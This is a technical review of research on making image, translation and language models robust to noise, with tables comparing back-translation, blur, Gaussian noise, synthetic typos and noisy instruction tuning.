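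Choosing the prompt's examples carefully seldom improves the results. In *Use Random Selection for Now*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa on paraphrases and new examples from three language models. They compared eight ways of choosing the prompt's examples with random choice and with using no examples. On data from the same source, random choice was best most often, in 20 of 63 cases. On data from other sources, a method that picks dissimilar examples from the language model's own output was best most often, but in only 14 cases. The comparison did not include back-translation.

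### Changed wording, clean spelling

Back-translation changes words and sentence structure but usually corrects spelling. "This flim was realy good" might become "Ce film était vraiment bon" in French, then "This film was really good" in English. Training a classifier on the result therefore doesn't expose it to new kinds of typos.

*Improving Neural Machine Translation Robustness via Data Augmentation* (2019) argues that back-translating clean text has limited value for making translation systems robust because it removes most types of noise. Translating noisy text forward helped more because the system could learn from real noisy sentences paired with their translations. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, treats fine-tuning on deliberately misspelt text as a separate approach from back-translation.

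Pretrained models are also much more vulnerable to changed characters than to changed words, so back-translated paraphrases address the smaller weakness. *NL-Augmenter* (2021) reports that word-level changes lowered the performance of a large RoBERTa model on MNLI by an average of 4.4%, while character-level changes lowered it by more than 31%.

Robustness to one set of paraphrases only partly carries over to others. In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019) trained a network to interpret requests about weather and alarms. They added back-translations through Spanish or Czech, then tested the network on paraphrases made in different ways. The table gives the share of requests it interpreted entirely correctly.

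| Added training paraphrases | Spanish test (%) | Czech test (%) | Czech test, different translation system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 34.2 | 28.4 |
| Through Spanish | 41.5 | 41.4 | 36.0 |
| Through Czech | 32.0 | 50.7 | 37.0 |

Training on paraphrases back-translated through Spanish raised the score by 20.1 points on the Spanish test and 7.2 points on the Czech test, or 36% of the Spanish gain. Training on paraphrases back-translated through Czech retained 64% of its gain on the Spanish test and 52% on Czech paraphrases from a different system. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell slightly, from 87.1% to 86.8%. The starting scores are low because the researchers kept only paraphrases that had changed the original network's prediction. The network was not pretrained, so the percentages may differ for BERT or RoBERTa.

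Lee and colleagues tested robustness by adding five kinds of noise to test sentences from AG News, SST-2, MR and TREC. Two were back-translations made with the same German translation model as the training paraphrases. The other three replaced words with synonyms, changed numbers or place names, and randomly deleted, added or reordered characters.

They report better accuracy on noisy text after pretraining on paraphrases, most clearly on the two back-translation tests. But they show these results only as a chart of gains over the original BERT and RoBERTa models, so it is hard to judge how much robustness the pretraining added. For example, the full method raised BERT's accuracy on clean SST-2 sentences by 1.4 points, so an equal gain on misspelt sentences would mean that typos still lowered accuracy by as much as before. To show that paraphrases protect against typos, a study would need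 to compare the drop in accuracy from clean to misspelt text with and without pretraining on paraphrases.

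## Training on one noise and testing on another

Back-translation tends to correct spelling, so a developer who wants a model to tolerate typos has to add them to the training text. The equivalent for images is to add grain or blur. No developer can anticipate every kind of noise, so the value of this training depends on how well its benefit carries over from one kind to another. In early experiments on images and machine translation, the benefit often did not carry over. Later experiments with different noise achieved clear gains.

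### Blur, and two noises that look alike

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, fine-tuned the image network VGG-16 for three epochs on mixtures of sharp and blurred ImageNet photographs. They simulated defocus, which spreads each point of the image into a disc, and camera shake, which smears it along a random path. They also tested on blur from straight horizontal motion. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the five the network rates most likely.

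| Test images | No fine-tuning (%) | Sharp and defocus (%) | Sharp and camera shake (%) | Strong defocus only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 16.1 |
| Strong defocus | 61.0 | 87.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 28.0 |

Training on defocus raised accuracy on camera shake by 11.8 points, 59% of the gain from training on camera shake itself. But it lowered accuracy on horizontal motion by 2.7 points. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest this is because defocus blurs an image equally in all directions, while straight motion blurs it in only one. Training on camera shake helped with all three blurs, perhaps because its 10,000 random paths ran in many directions. These results are more mixed than Hendrycks and Dietterich's summary of them.

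The last column shows that leaving sharp images out of training made the network slightly better on strongly defocused images but almost useless on ordinary photographs.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found a much clearer failure. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one type of distortion, to sort images into 16 broad classes. On its training distortion, each network beat human observers, who saw every image for a fifth of a second. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to the chance level of 6.25% on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. Training on uniform noise helped just as little with salt-and-pepper noise. The two noises look similar to people, though the researchers compared them only informally.

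Training on more types of distortion did not make networks robust to a noise left out of training. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight distortions each, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Accuracy on the missing noise was 11% to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it.

The noise in these experiments was very strong. Half of the salt-and-pepper levels replaced at least 50% of the pixels, and the highest replaced 95%. The researchers removed the images' colour and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. At such levels, a network may have to learn the statistics of one particular noise to recognise anything, and that knowledge may not help with another noise.

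### Tuned Gaussian noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, point out that Geirhos and colleagues used much stronger noise than they did. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch and leaving the other half clean. For the noisy images, training minimises the average-case loss. Each pixel in these images gets its own random change δ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the program clips anything outside that range.

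Rusak and colleagues tuned σ and found that about 0.5 worked best. At that strength, the noise pushes a mid-grey pixel past one end of the range about 32% of the time, and clipping then makes it pure black or pure white. Clipped Gaussian noise therefore looks partly like salt-and-pepper noise, which may help to explain why it prepared the network for both kinds of noise.

Matching the test noise more closely did not improve accuracy overall. When the researchers drew σ at random from the five levels of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (0.08 to 0.38), average accuracy on the three noise types was about 65%, compared with 58% for a fixed σ of 0.5. But accuracy on the other 12 corruption types was 45.2%, compared with 47.1% for the fixed σ.

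### Noise that a second network learns

Rusak and colleagues also trained a small network, the generator, to produce the most damaging noise it could. The generator turns random numbers into a change for each pixel, independently of its neighbours. Training alternates between the two networks:

min over θ, max over φ of [mean of ℓ(h_θ(x + δ), y)], with δ drawn from generator φ

Training adjusts the generator's parameters φ to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier's parameters θ to lower it. The overall size of the noise δ is fixed, since otherwise the generator could raise the loss by adding enough noise to hide the image. An ordinary adversarial attack computes a separate change for each image, whereas the generator never receives the image and learns one distribution of noise for all images.

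The standard ResNet-50 misclassified a typical image once Gaussian noise reached a size of 39.0, but learned noise had to reach only 16.2.

A classifier trained only against the latest noise generator might become less robust to noise from earlier versions. To prevent this, each batch contained 50% clean images, 30% with noise from the current generator and 20% with noise from older versions. Leaving out the older versions lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.1% to 48.9%.

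### Results by corruption type

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severities. Speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter parts of an image, is not among the 15 corruption types tested.

| Corruption | Standard (%) | Speckle (%) | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 (%) | Learned noise (%) | AugMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 55 | 58 | 65 | 41 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 58 | 59 | 66 | 41 |
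| Impulse noise | 24 | 49 | 57 | 64 | 38 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 43 | 47 | 47 | 48 |
| Frosted glass | 27 | 32 | 38 | 37 | 35 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 40 | 43 | 43 | 54 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 36 | 42 | 40 | 49 |
| Snow | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 40 |
| Frost | 38 | 41 | 44 | 46 | 44 |
| Fog | 46 | 46 | 44 | 44 | 47 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 68 | 70 | 69 |
| Contrast | 39 | 41 | 39 | 43 | 51 |
| Elastic distortion | 45 | 47 | 50 | 49 | 52 |
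| Pixelation | 45 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 57 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 58 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Training on Gaussian noise raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 49.4%, slightly above AugMix's 48.3%, and barely changed clean accuracy. Much of that gain came from the three noise types, one of which was used in training. With those three left out of the average, Gaussian training raised accuracy by 4.8 points, from 42.3% to 47.1%, while AugMix raised it by 8.1 points. Gaussian training gained about 31 points on noise, 7 on blur, 6 on digital corruptions and less than 2 on weather.

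The speckle result is the clearest counterexample to the finding of Geirhos and colleagues. The network trained on speckle noise had not been trained on any of the three noise types in the test, yet its accuracy rose by 25 to 31 points on each. One of the three was impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise.

Learned noise was 1.7 points better than Gaussian noise across all 15 types but only 0.6 points better on the 12 that are not noise. A second version of the generator could link neighbouring pixels into small clumps. It raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, probably because the clumps look a little like snowflakes. Adding Stylized ImageNet to this version gave 50.6% on the 12 types, about the same as AugMix's 50.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 74.1%.

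These experiments came before ImageNet-C-bar, so they don't show how much of the gain would remain on dissimilar corruptions. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to only part of each image, kept just 13% of its gain on ImageNet-C-bar.

### Noise strength and training method

In an earlier study, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) got smaller gains from training Inception-v3, another image network, with Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues repeated the test on the same type of network.

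| | Ford and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | Pretrained network |
| Images with added noise | All | Half |
| Noise strength σ | Random, from 0 to 0.4 | Fixed at 0.4 |
| ImageNet-C accuracy, standard (%) | 38.8 | 41.6 |
| ImageNet-C accuracy, noise training (%) | 42.7 | 49.5 |

The gain doubled from 3.9 to 7.9 points, although the network and the maximum noise strength were the same. The two procedures differ in three ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible. Rusak and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with noise for 120 epochs and got worse results than with fine-tuning, which suggests that the starting point matters.

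The best noise strength also depends on the images. On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues found that training with σ up to 0.4 cut accuracy on the mildest contrast corruption from 94.7% to 76.5%, while training with σ up to 0.1 cut it to 90.5%. A network can average the noise over many pixels of the same object in a large photograph, but CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 images have few pixels to average.

### The frequency account

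Training on noise makes a model much more robust to some corruptions, but it barely helps with others and can even reduce robustness to them. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine details that change from one pixel to the next.

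A corruption C changes an image X by C(X) − X, and this difference also has low-frequency and high-frequency parts. Yin and colleagues measure the high-frequency share as

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

where H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. Suppose a corruption brightens four neighbouring pixels by 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. This is a steady increase of 0.2 plus an alternating change of +0.1 and −0.1. The squares of the total changes add up to 0.20, and those of the alternating part add up to 0.04, so the high-frequency share is 20%.

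Natural images consist mainly of low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. The noise therefore obscures fine detail, which is high-frequency, much more than broad shapes. According to Yin and colleagues, a network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail and more on low frequencies. This helps when a corruption damages fine detail, but hurts when it changes broad patterns of light and dark, as fog and reduced contrast do.

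Their results follow this pattern. The table shows the accuracy of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, each trained with and without Gaussian noise.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, standard (%) | CIFAR-10, noise training (%) | ImageNet, standard (%) | ImageNet, noise training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 42.1 | 67.9 |
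| Frosted glass | 56.8 | 80.5 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |
| All corruptions tested | 77.3 | 82.9 | 50.9 | 57.4 |

How much noise training appears to help depends on how the errors are averaged. On CIFAR-10-C, it reduced the average error by 5.6 points, about a quarter. But when Yin and colleagues divided the error on each corruption by the standard network's error, as in the mCE, the average was 98%, almost no improvement. Error on fog had nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%, and a ratio that high cancels several large gains in the average.

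The most direct support for the account comes from a network trained without noise. Yin and colleagues filtered the high frequencies out of every image before it reached the network. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on frosted glass, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. Relying on low frequencies is therefore enough to produce the trade-off.

### Why the harm from fog can disappear

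Rusak and colleagues found that noise training did almost no harm to accuracy on the same two corruptions. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44% on fog and stayed at 39% on contrast. File compression may explain much of the difference from Yin and colleagues' results. The published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, but Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory and tested on the uncompressed images.

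Ford and colleagues tested the same two networks both ways. These are averages over the five severities:

| Corruption | Uncompressed, standard (%) | Uncompressed, noise training (%) | JPEG, standard (%) | JPEG, noise training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 59.9 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

Noise training lowered accuracy by about six points on uncompressed images but barely lowered it on JPEG files. Compression adds fine artefacts, which a noise-trained network tolerates better, and this benefit seems to cancel the harm from fog or low contrast. A developer whose camera produces uncompressed images could therefore lose accuracy without the standard benchmark showing it.

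### Where frequency is not enough

Frequency alone does not determine whether training on a noise helps with a corruption. Yin and colleagues created "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency and therefore mostly low-frequency, and trained a network on it. Accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3% on the heaviest fog, and also fell on lighter fog. They suggest that a network can do without high frequencies but not low ones, because so much of the information in natural images is at low frequencies. Noise can also match fog's frequencies and still look quite unlike it. Mintun and colleagues' minimal sample distance compares corruptions by a network's features, so it might detect such differences.

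Yin and colleagues also repeated the leave-one-out test of Geirhos and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C, with a much better result. They trained on all the corruptions they could implement except one, then tested on the missing one. Accuracy was higher than with standard training for 12 of the 13 types tested. It rose from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise and from 82.3% to 90.2% on contrast. On brightness, the one exception, it fell by less than a point. Most corruptions in the set are similar to another one, as shot noise is to speckle noise, and the noise is milder than in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues. Success on a left-out type may be weak evidence of success on a corruption unlike any in training.

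### Scrambled letters and natural misspellings

Translation research produced a similar pair of results. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested three systems that translated TED talks from French, German or Czech into English. Char2char processes text letter by letter, and Nematus processes fragments of words. CharCNN, the only one the researchers trained themselves, builds a representation of each word by sliding filters across its letters.

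They used five types of noise. Here is what the first four do to the word "noise":

- **Swap** exchanges two neighbouring letters, but not the first or last ("nosie").
- **Middle scrambling** shuffles everything between the first and last letters ("nisoe").
- **Full scrambling** shuffles all the letters ("iones").
- **Keyboard typos** replace one letter with a neighbouring key ("noide").
- **Natural errors** are misspellings that people made in Wikipedia articles or language learners' essays.

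The program applied swaps and middle scrambling to every word of at least four letters, and natural errors to the 40% to 51% of test words that had a recorded misspelling.

All three systems did badly on noisy text after training on clean text. Swaps lowered charCNN's BLEU score for German from 34.8 to 9.3 and Nematus's from 34.2 to 3.4. Belinkov and Bisk then trained new versions of charCNN on noisy text and tested each one on every type of noise. The table gives BLEU scores for French.

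| Training text | Clean | Swap | Middle scrambling | Full scrambling | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swap | 39.0 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Middle scrambling | 42.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| Full scrambling | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard | 38.5 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural | 28.8 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
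| Full scrambling, keyboard and natural | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on full scrambling also taught the system to handle swaps and middle scrambling, but training on either of those did not prepare it for full scrambling. The system can handle full scrambling only by ignoring the order of the letters. "Noise", "nosie" and "iones" then all look the same to it, so milder scrambling makes no difference. A system trained on swaps can still rely on the first and last letters, which full scrambling moves.

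CharCNN's filters fit this explanation. After training on full scrambling, each filter gave nearly equal weight to all the letter positions it covered, which amounts to averaging the letters. Averaging does not help with keyboard typos because they introduce a letter that was not in the word.

Only training that included natural errors helped much with natural errors. Training on the four types of synthetic noise gave BLEU scores between 16.4 and 18.2 on natural errors, about the same as training on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural errors in German and classed 34% as phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% as missing letters, an error that none of their synthetic noise produced.

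Training on natural errors generalizes less well than it appears to, because the training and test errors came from the same list. The German list covered only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, so the system could learn many of the test misspellings individually. Training on natural errors also lowered the score on clean French from 42.5 to 28.8.

### Deleting and inserting letters

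Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reached the opposite conclusion about synthetic noise. They used the same TED talks and largely the same sources of natural errors, but kept all the natural errors for testing. During training, a program applied one of four operations to random words:

- deleting a letter ("whale" becomes "whle")
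- inserting a letter ("wxhale")
- substituting a random letter ("whalz")
- swapping two neighbouring letters ("wahle")

Each word had a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance of undergoing each of the four operations, so about eight words would change in a 20-word sentence. The program drew new errors every time it reused a sentence, whereas Belinkov and Bisk made one fixed noisy copy of the training set.

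| Source language | Words misspelt in the test (%) | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0 | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| German | 10 | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| German | 39 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| French | 0 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| French | 13 | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| French | 54 | 11.5 | 19.4 |
| Czech | 0 | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| Czech | 6 | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Czech | 25 | 16.6 | 18.9 |

At the highest error rates, noise training recovered 50% of the BLEU points lost to misspellings in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. It changed scores on clean text by less than one point. The gains were smaller at realistic error rates. When about 2% of German words were misspelt, noise training raised the BLEU score by only 0.2 points.

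Karpukhin and colleagues trained German systems with one operation at a time, then with all but one, to see which operations mattered. They tested these systems at the highest error rate, where a system trained on clean data scored 12.5 and one trained with all four operations scored 23.3.

| Operation | BLEU with only this operation | BLEU with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.4 | 15.0 |
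| Insertion | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Substitution | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Swap | 14.0 | 23.1 |

Deletion helped most, followed by insertion. Without deletion, the other three operations together did no better than insertion alone. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletion and insertion matter because they change the distances between letters, so the filters must learn to find familiar letter groups in unexpected places. Substitution was slightly harmful by itself, but removing it from the mixture lowered the score by 3.1 points, so the operations evidently work better in combination.

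### Explaining the disagreement

The type of noise is the best-supported explanation for why the two studies' results differ. Belinkov and Bisk did not use deletion or insertion, the two operations that helped most in Karpukhin and colleagues' later study. The results were fairly similar where the noise was similar. Training on keyboard typos, a form of substitution, barely changed Belinkov and Bisk's score on natural German errors (14.0 without the typos and 13.9 with them), and training on substitution alone lowered Karpukhin and colleagues' score by half a point.

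The amount of noise probably matters too. Training with swaps in nearly all longer words lowered Belinkov and Bisk's score on natural German errors by 0.7 points, while swaps in about a tenth of words raised Karpukhin and colleagues' score by 1.6. Heavy noise also hurt performance on clean text more. But neither study varied the amount of noise while keeping the type the same. An experiment with deletion in every word, or scrambling in only a tenth of words, would separate the effect of amount from that of type.

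The model is a less likely cause. Both studies used filters over letters to represent words, although Karpukhin and colleagues used a transformer for the rest of the system and Belinkov and Bisk used an older recurrent design. After training on clean text, the two models scored similarly on German, both on clean text (34.8 and 34.2) and on natural errors (14.0 and 12.5). They were about equally fragile before noise training, but they might not benefit equally from it.

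### Text from real users

The two studies above inserted recorded misspellings into clean transcripts. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) instead used 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into a translation website, each with a corrected version. They used statistics on other Czech writing to generate training errors, including misspellings, missing accents, wrong punctuation and changed word order.

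Noise training raised the BLEU score on the original sentences from 43.3 to 47.0 and lowered it on the corrected ones from 50.9 to 50.5. The gain recovered about half of the 7.6 points that the standard system had lost to users' errors. Running an automatic grammar corrector before the standard system helped less, raising the score to 44.1.

Náplava and colleagues also found that the number of errors affected systems trained on clean text much more than the type of error did. This is consistent with the importance of deletion and insertion in training, because errors that do equal damage may need different training to fix. In a related test on Czech grammatical analysis, training worked best when the training text had an error rate close to that of the test text.

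Training on synthetic typos did not help Karpukhin and colleagues' models translate Reddit posts overall. BLEU rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English but fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French. The posts contain few misspellings but plenty of slang, emoticons and new words. Shortening "catholique" to "catho", for example, removes five letters, whereas the training noise never altered more than one or two letters in a word.

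Fine-tuning on real Reddit posts and their translations was much more effective. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Robustness via Data Augmentation*, it raised BLEU by about six points in both directions, with only 19,000 sentence pairs for French to English and 36,000 for English to French. A system also learns Reddit's vocabulary and style from those pairs, so the gain does not measure robustness to noise alone.

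## Noise-aware fine-tuning of large language models

Spelling mistakes in a question lower the accuracy of large language models, even though the models learn from web text that contains plenty of typos. Several recent studies have fine-tuned models on noisy text or speech to reduce this loss of accuracy. The gains are often small, and few of the studies tested noise that was absent from training.

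### What typos still cost

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests in ways meant to leave the correct answers unchanged. The table gives average accuracy for two open models and two leading commercial models of 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. "Extra spaces" means runs of up to ten spaces at random points in the text. "Worst paraphrase" is the lowest score on three sets of paraphrases that GPT-4o wrote.

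| Model | Original (%) | Typos (%) | Extra spaces (%) | Worst paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 64.7 | 69.5 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 65.5 |

Typos lowered these models' scores by 4.3 to 9.3 points. Paraphrases lowered three of the models' scores by less than a point, which is another reason to expect little protection from back-translation. GPT-5 was the exception, losing 5.7 points. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their wording.

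Each word in the typo test had a 50% chance of getting a typo, but the questions nearly always remained answerable. The researchers used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions with typos, missing function words, or split or merged words, and it found only five that had lost essential information. Step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.4 points to three kinds of word-level noise, compared with 2.8 without it.

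### How one wrong letter changes several tokens

Most language models process text as tokens, which are common words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. "Great" is usually a single token. If a typo turns it into "grxat", the tokeniser (the program that divides the text) has no entry for the new word and might split it into "gr", "x" and "at". The model then receives three fragments that have little to do with the original word.

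Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured this effect with the token-edit distance:

token-edit distance = (tokens inserted, deleted or replaced) / (tokens in the clean text)

If "This film was great" has four tokens, changing "great" to "grxat" replaces one token and adds two, so the distance is 3/4. Deleting "great" removes one token, so the distance is 1/4. Across five tokeniser families, one wrong character changed between 2.7 and 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word changed between 1.0 and 1.7.

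When Tao and colleagues altered 10% of characters, the token-edit distance was six to ten times as large as when they deleted 10% of words. Much of the difference arises because character noise affects more words. If each letter has a 10% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of containing an error, about four times its 10% chance of being deleted.

CANINE provides better evidence that tokenisation matters, because this model treats every character as a separate token. Tao and colleagues trained CANINE and three ordinary models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. With 10% of characters wrong, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the others kept 49% to 55%. With 10% of words missing, all four kept 85% to 90%.

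For the same token-edit distance, a word edit moved a model's internal representation about three times as far as a character edit, presumably because removing a word also removes its meaning.

Tokenisation is another reason to be cautious about older results. Belinkov and Bisk, like Karpukhin and colleagues, used noise to train translation systems that built words from individual letters. A model with larger tokens may not benefit from this training in the same way.

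### Six kinds of noisy instruction

Instruction tuning teaches a language model to follow requests by training it on instructions paired with good answers. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested whether noise in those instructions makes the model more robust. They combined three datasets with 122,806 examples and altered instructions in six ways:

- deleting function words, such as "the" and "of"
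- deleting a random quarter of the words
- shuffling a quarter of the words
- replacing a quarter of the words with BERT's predictions
- inserting extra words that BERT predicted
- misspelling a quarter of the words

The program did not change the answers or any text that an instruction referred to. The researchers made five training sets, with noise in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions, and fine-tuned two Qwen-2.5 and two Llama-3.1 models on each. The table shows accuracy when every test instruction was noisy. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) has 23 difficult reasoning tasks, which the models worked through step by step.

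| Model (billions of parameters) | MMLU, no tuning (%) | MMLU, clean tuning (%) | MMLU, 100% noisy tuning (%) | BBH, no tuning (%) | BBH, clean tuning (%) | BBH, 100% noisy tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (7) | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama (8) | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen (72) | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama (70) | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

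Compared with clean tuning, noisy tuning raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 points on MMLU and about one point on BBH. Of the eight gains, only Llama-70B's 1.4 points on MMLU and Qwen-7B's 3.2 points on BBH are clearly larger than the variation between runs.

Most of Qwen-7B's gain was a recovery of performance lost to instruction tuning. Clean tuning had lowered its BBH score from 54.9% to 50.6%, and noisy tuning recovered only part of that loss. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, it scored slightly lower after noisy tuning than after clean tuning (42.1% against 43.2%).

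Llama-70B's improvement is more convincing, but only part of it was greater robustness to noise. Noisy tuning reduced the model's loss from noise on MMLU from 6.7 points to 5.8, and also raised its accuracy on clean instructions from 78.1% to 78.6%.

All of these tests used the same six types of noise as the training, so they do not show whether the benefit carries over to other types. Alajrami and colleagues also trained versions of Llama-8B on a single type of noise, either deleting function words or shuffling, but tested those versions only on clean prompts.

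The shuffling experiments may explain the small gains. When Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every training instruction, Llama-8B did about as well on clean tests as it did after training on intact instructions. They suggest that a model can often infer the task from the rest of the example. If so, it could learn to produce the right answer without getting better at deciphering the instruction.

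Data augmentation also assumes that the correct answer stays the same, which is not true for some noise. If the program deletes "French" from "Translate the sentence into French", the prompt no longer specifies the language, and a French answer is no longer clearly correct. The same problem affects test questions. Llama-70B answered a question about adjective order correctly when it contained misspellings, but not when the words "sentence" and "order" were missing. More training on noise may not fix such errors.

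### Training on characters, testing on words

Tao and colleagues tested transfer between character noise and word noise. They started with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Training makes the lists for matching sentences more similar. Half of the matching pairs consisted of a clean sentence and a copy with wrong characters.

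With 10% of characters wrong, the resulting model kept 59% of its clean score, compared with 52% after ordinary training. It improved only on character noise and was slightly worse on clean text. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise worked at least as well against wrong characters and preserved robustness to word noise.

Tao and colleagues continued training nine large language models on text with character noise and six on text with word noise. They then measured how much each model's next-token predictions differed between clean and noisy text, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which AugMix also uses in its loss.

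| Further training | Divergence with character noise | Divergence with word noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Character noise | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Word noise | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Training on word noise apparently helped with character noise as much as training on character noise did. But the two kinds of training used different groups of models, and no group received further training on clean text, so some or all of the improvement could come from the extra training itself.

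A model with low divergence can also still give wrong answers. Tao and colleagues measured accuracy in a separate experiment, adding character noise to some of the inputs during instruction tuning. They tested two Qwen2.5 models on AG News (news topics) and SST-2 (film opinions). Each cell gives accuracy after clean tuning, then after noisy tuning.

| Model and test | No noise (%) | 10% of characters (%) | 20% of characters (%) | 30% of characters (%) |
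|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, AG News | 67 / 68 | 67 / 69 | 62 / 67 | 46 / 59 |
| Qwen-1.5B, SST-2 | 90 / 87 | 79 / 77 | 71 / 68 | 57 / 62 |
| Qwen-7B, AG News | 76 / 72 | 76 / 73 | 76 / 71 | 61 / 66 |
| Qwen-7B, SST-2 | 91 / 91 | 83 / 88 | 71 / 77 | 55 / 74 |

The paper's main text highlights Qwen-7B's results on SST-2, where noisy tuning raised accuracy by 5, 6 and 19 points at 10%, 20% and 30% noise. These were the largest gains among the four combinations of model and dataset. In two of the others, noisy tuning lowered accuracy at noise levels up to 20%. The average gain across all four was only 0.5 points at 10% noise and 0.8 points at 20%, but 10.5 points at 30%. At 30% noise, about 83% of five-letter words contain an error, far more than in ordinary typing.

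Tao and colleagues describe clean accuracy as essentially unchanged, but their table shows losses of three and four points in two of the four cases.

### A collapse that looked like robustness

Noisy fine-tuning can also ruin a model. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of trained models on pairs of clean and misspelt text. The models seemed to become more robust, but their task accuracy fell to almost zero. Guessing would usually score higher on a classification task, so the models had probably stopped producing usable answers. A measure of consistency can miss this kind of failure because useless answers can also be consistent.

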